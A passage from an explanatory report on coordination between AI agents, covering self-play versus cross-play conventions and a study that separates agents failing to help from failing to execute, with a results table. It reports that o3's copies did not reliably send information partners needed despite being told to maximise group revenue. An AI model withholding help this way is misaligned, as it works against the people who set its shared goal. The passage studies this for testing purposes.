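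The task probably matters as well. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in Overcooked cross-play after revision, but as a text agent in Cat and Dog it chose the safe option at most 11% of the time. Cat and Dog ends after one signal, whereas Overcooked gives agents time to watch each other and correct a misunderstanding. Testing a program against itself also helps little in Cat and Dog, because a program with an arbitrary code scores a perfect 10 when paired with itself. The model would have to imagine a partner with the opposite code to discover the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes did something similar in the later study by writing alternative partners to test its programs against.

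Chirra and colleagues did not run their coding agents on the nine small games. That test, done with and without revision, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tasks. For now, the later results are good evidence that strong agents can adapt to strangers over a long interaction, but weaker evidence about a single simultaneous choice like Ana and Ben's.

When the researchers instead asked the models to maximise their self-play scores, the more capable models scored higher with themselves but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. More capable agents are better at both inventing and avoiding private conventions, so developers need to tell them which kind of partner to expect.

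### Failing to help or failing to coordinate

A poor joint result need not be a coordination failure, because an agent may not be trying to help or may not know how to carry out its part. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separated these problems using a task in which agents lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model shared 100 pieces of information over 20 rounds. Each copy had two tasks at a time and needed pieces that other copies held. A public list showed who held each piece, and agents kept any piece they sent. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue.

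The researchers then automated one side of the exchange. When the system made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer them, so a poor result pointed to a failure to help. In the other setup, the system answered every request and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks, so a poor result pointed to a failure to execute. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the number completed under perfect play.

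| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work when others helped it, but its copies did not reliably send what their partners needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent what its partners needed but did the work poorly even with help. Explicit instructions about when to request, send and submit roughly doubled the output of models that executed poorly, while a small bonus for each truthful answer helped models that withheld information. The models date from 2025, so the test method is now more useful than the ranking.

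Automating requests can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In the ordinary version, o3-mini sent 95 truthful answers for every 100 requests it received and completed half the possible tasks. With automated requests, it completed only 17%. The large number of automatic requests might explain that drop, but a general unwillingness to help would not. A tester should therefore check how often agents answer requests in the ordinary version before concluding that they are withholding help.

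For Ana and Ben, a simpler check is to tell one agent what the other has already chosen. If Ana knows that Ben has picked B and still picks A, she has misunderstood the game or wants something other than a good result. She may also predict his choice correctly but fail to act on the prediction, as GPT-4 did with a partner that alternated between the options. If each agent matches every choice they know about, and they miss only when choosing at the same time, the problem is coordination.
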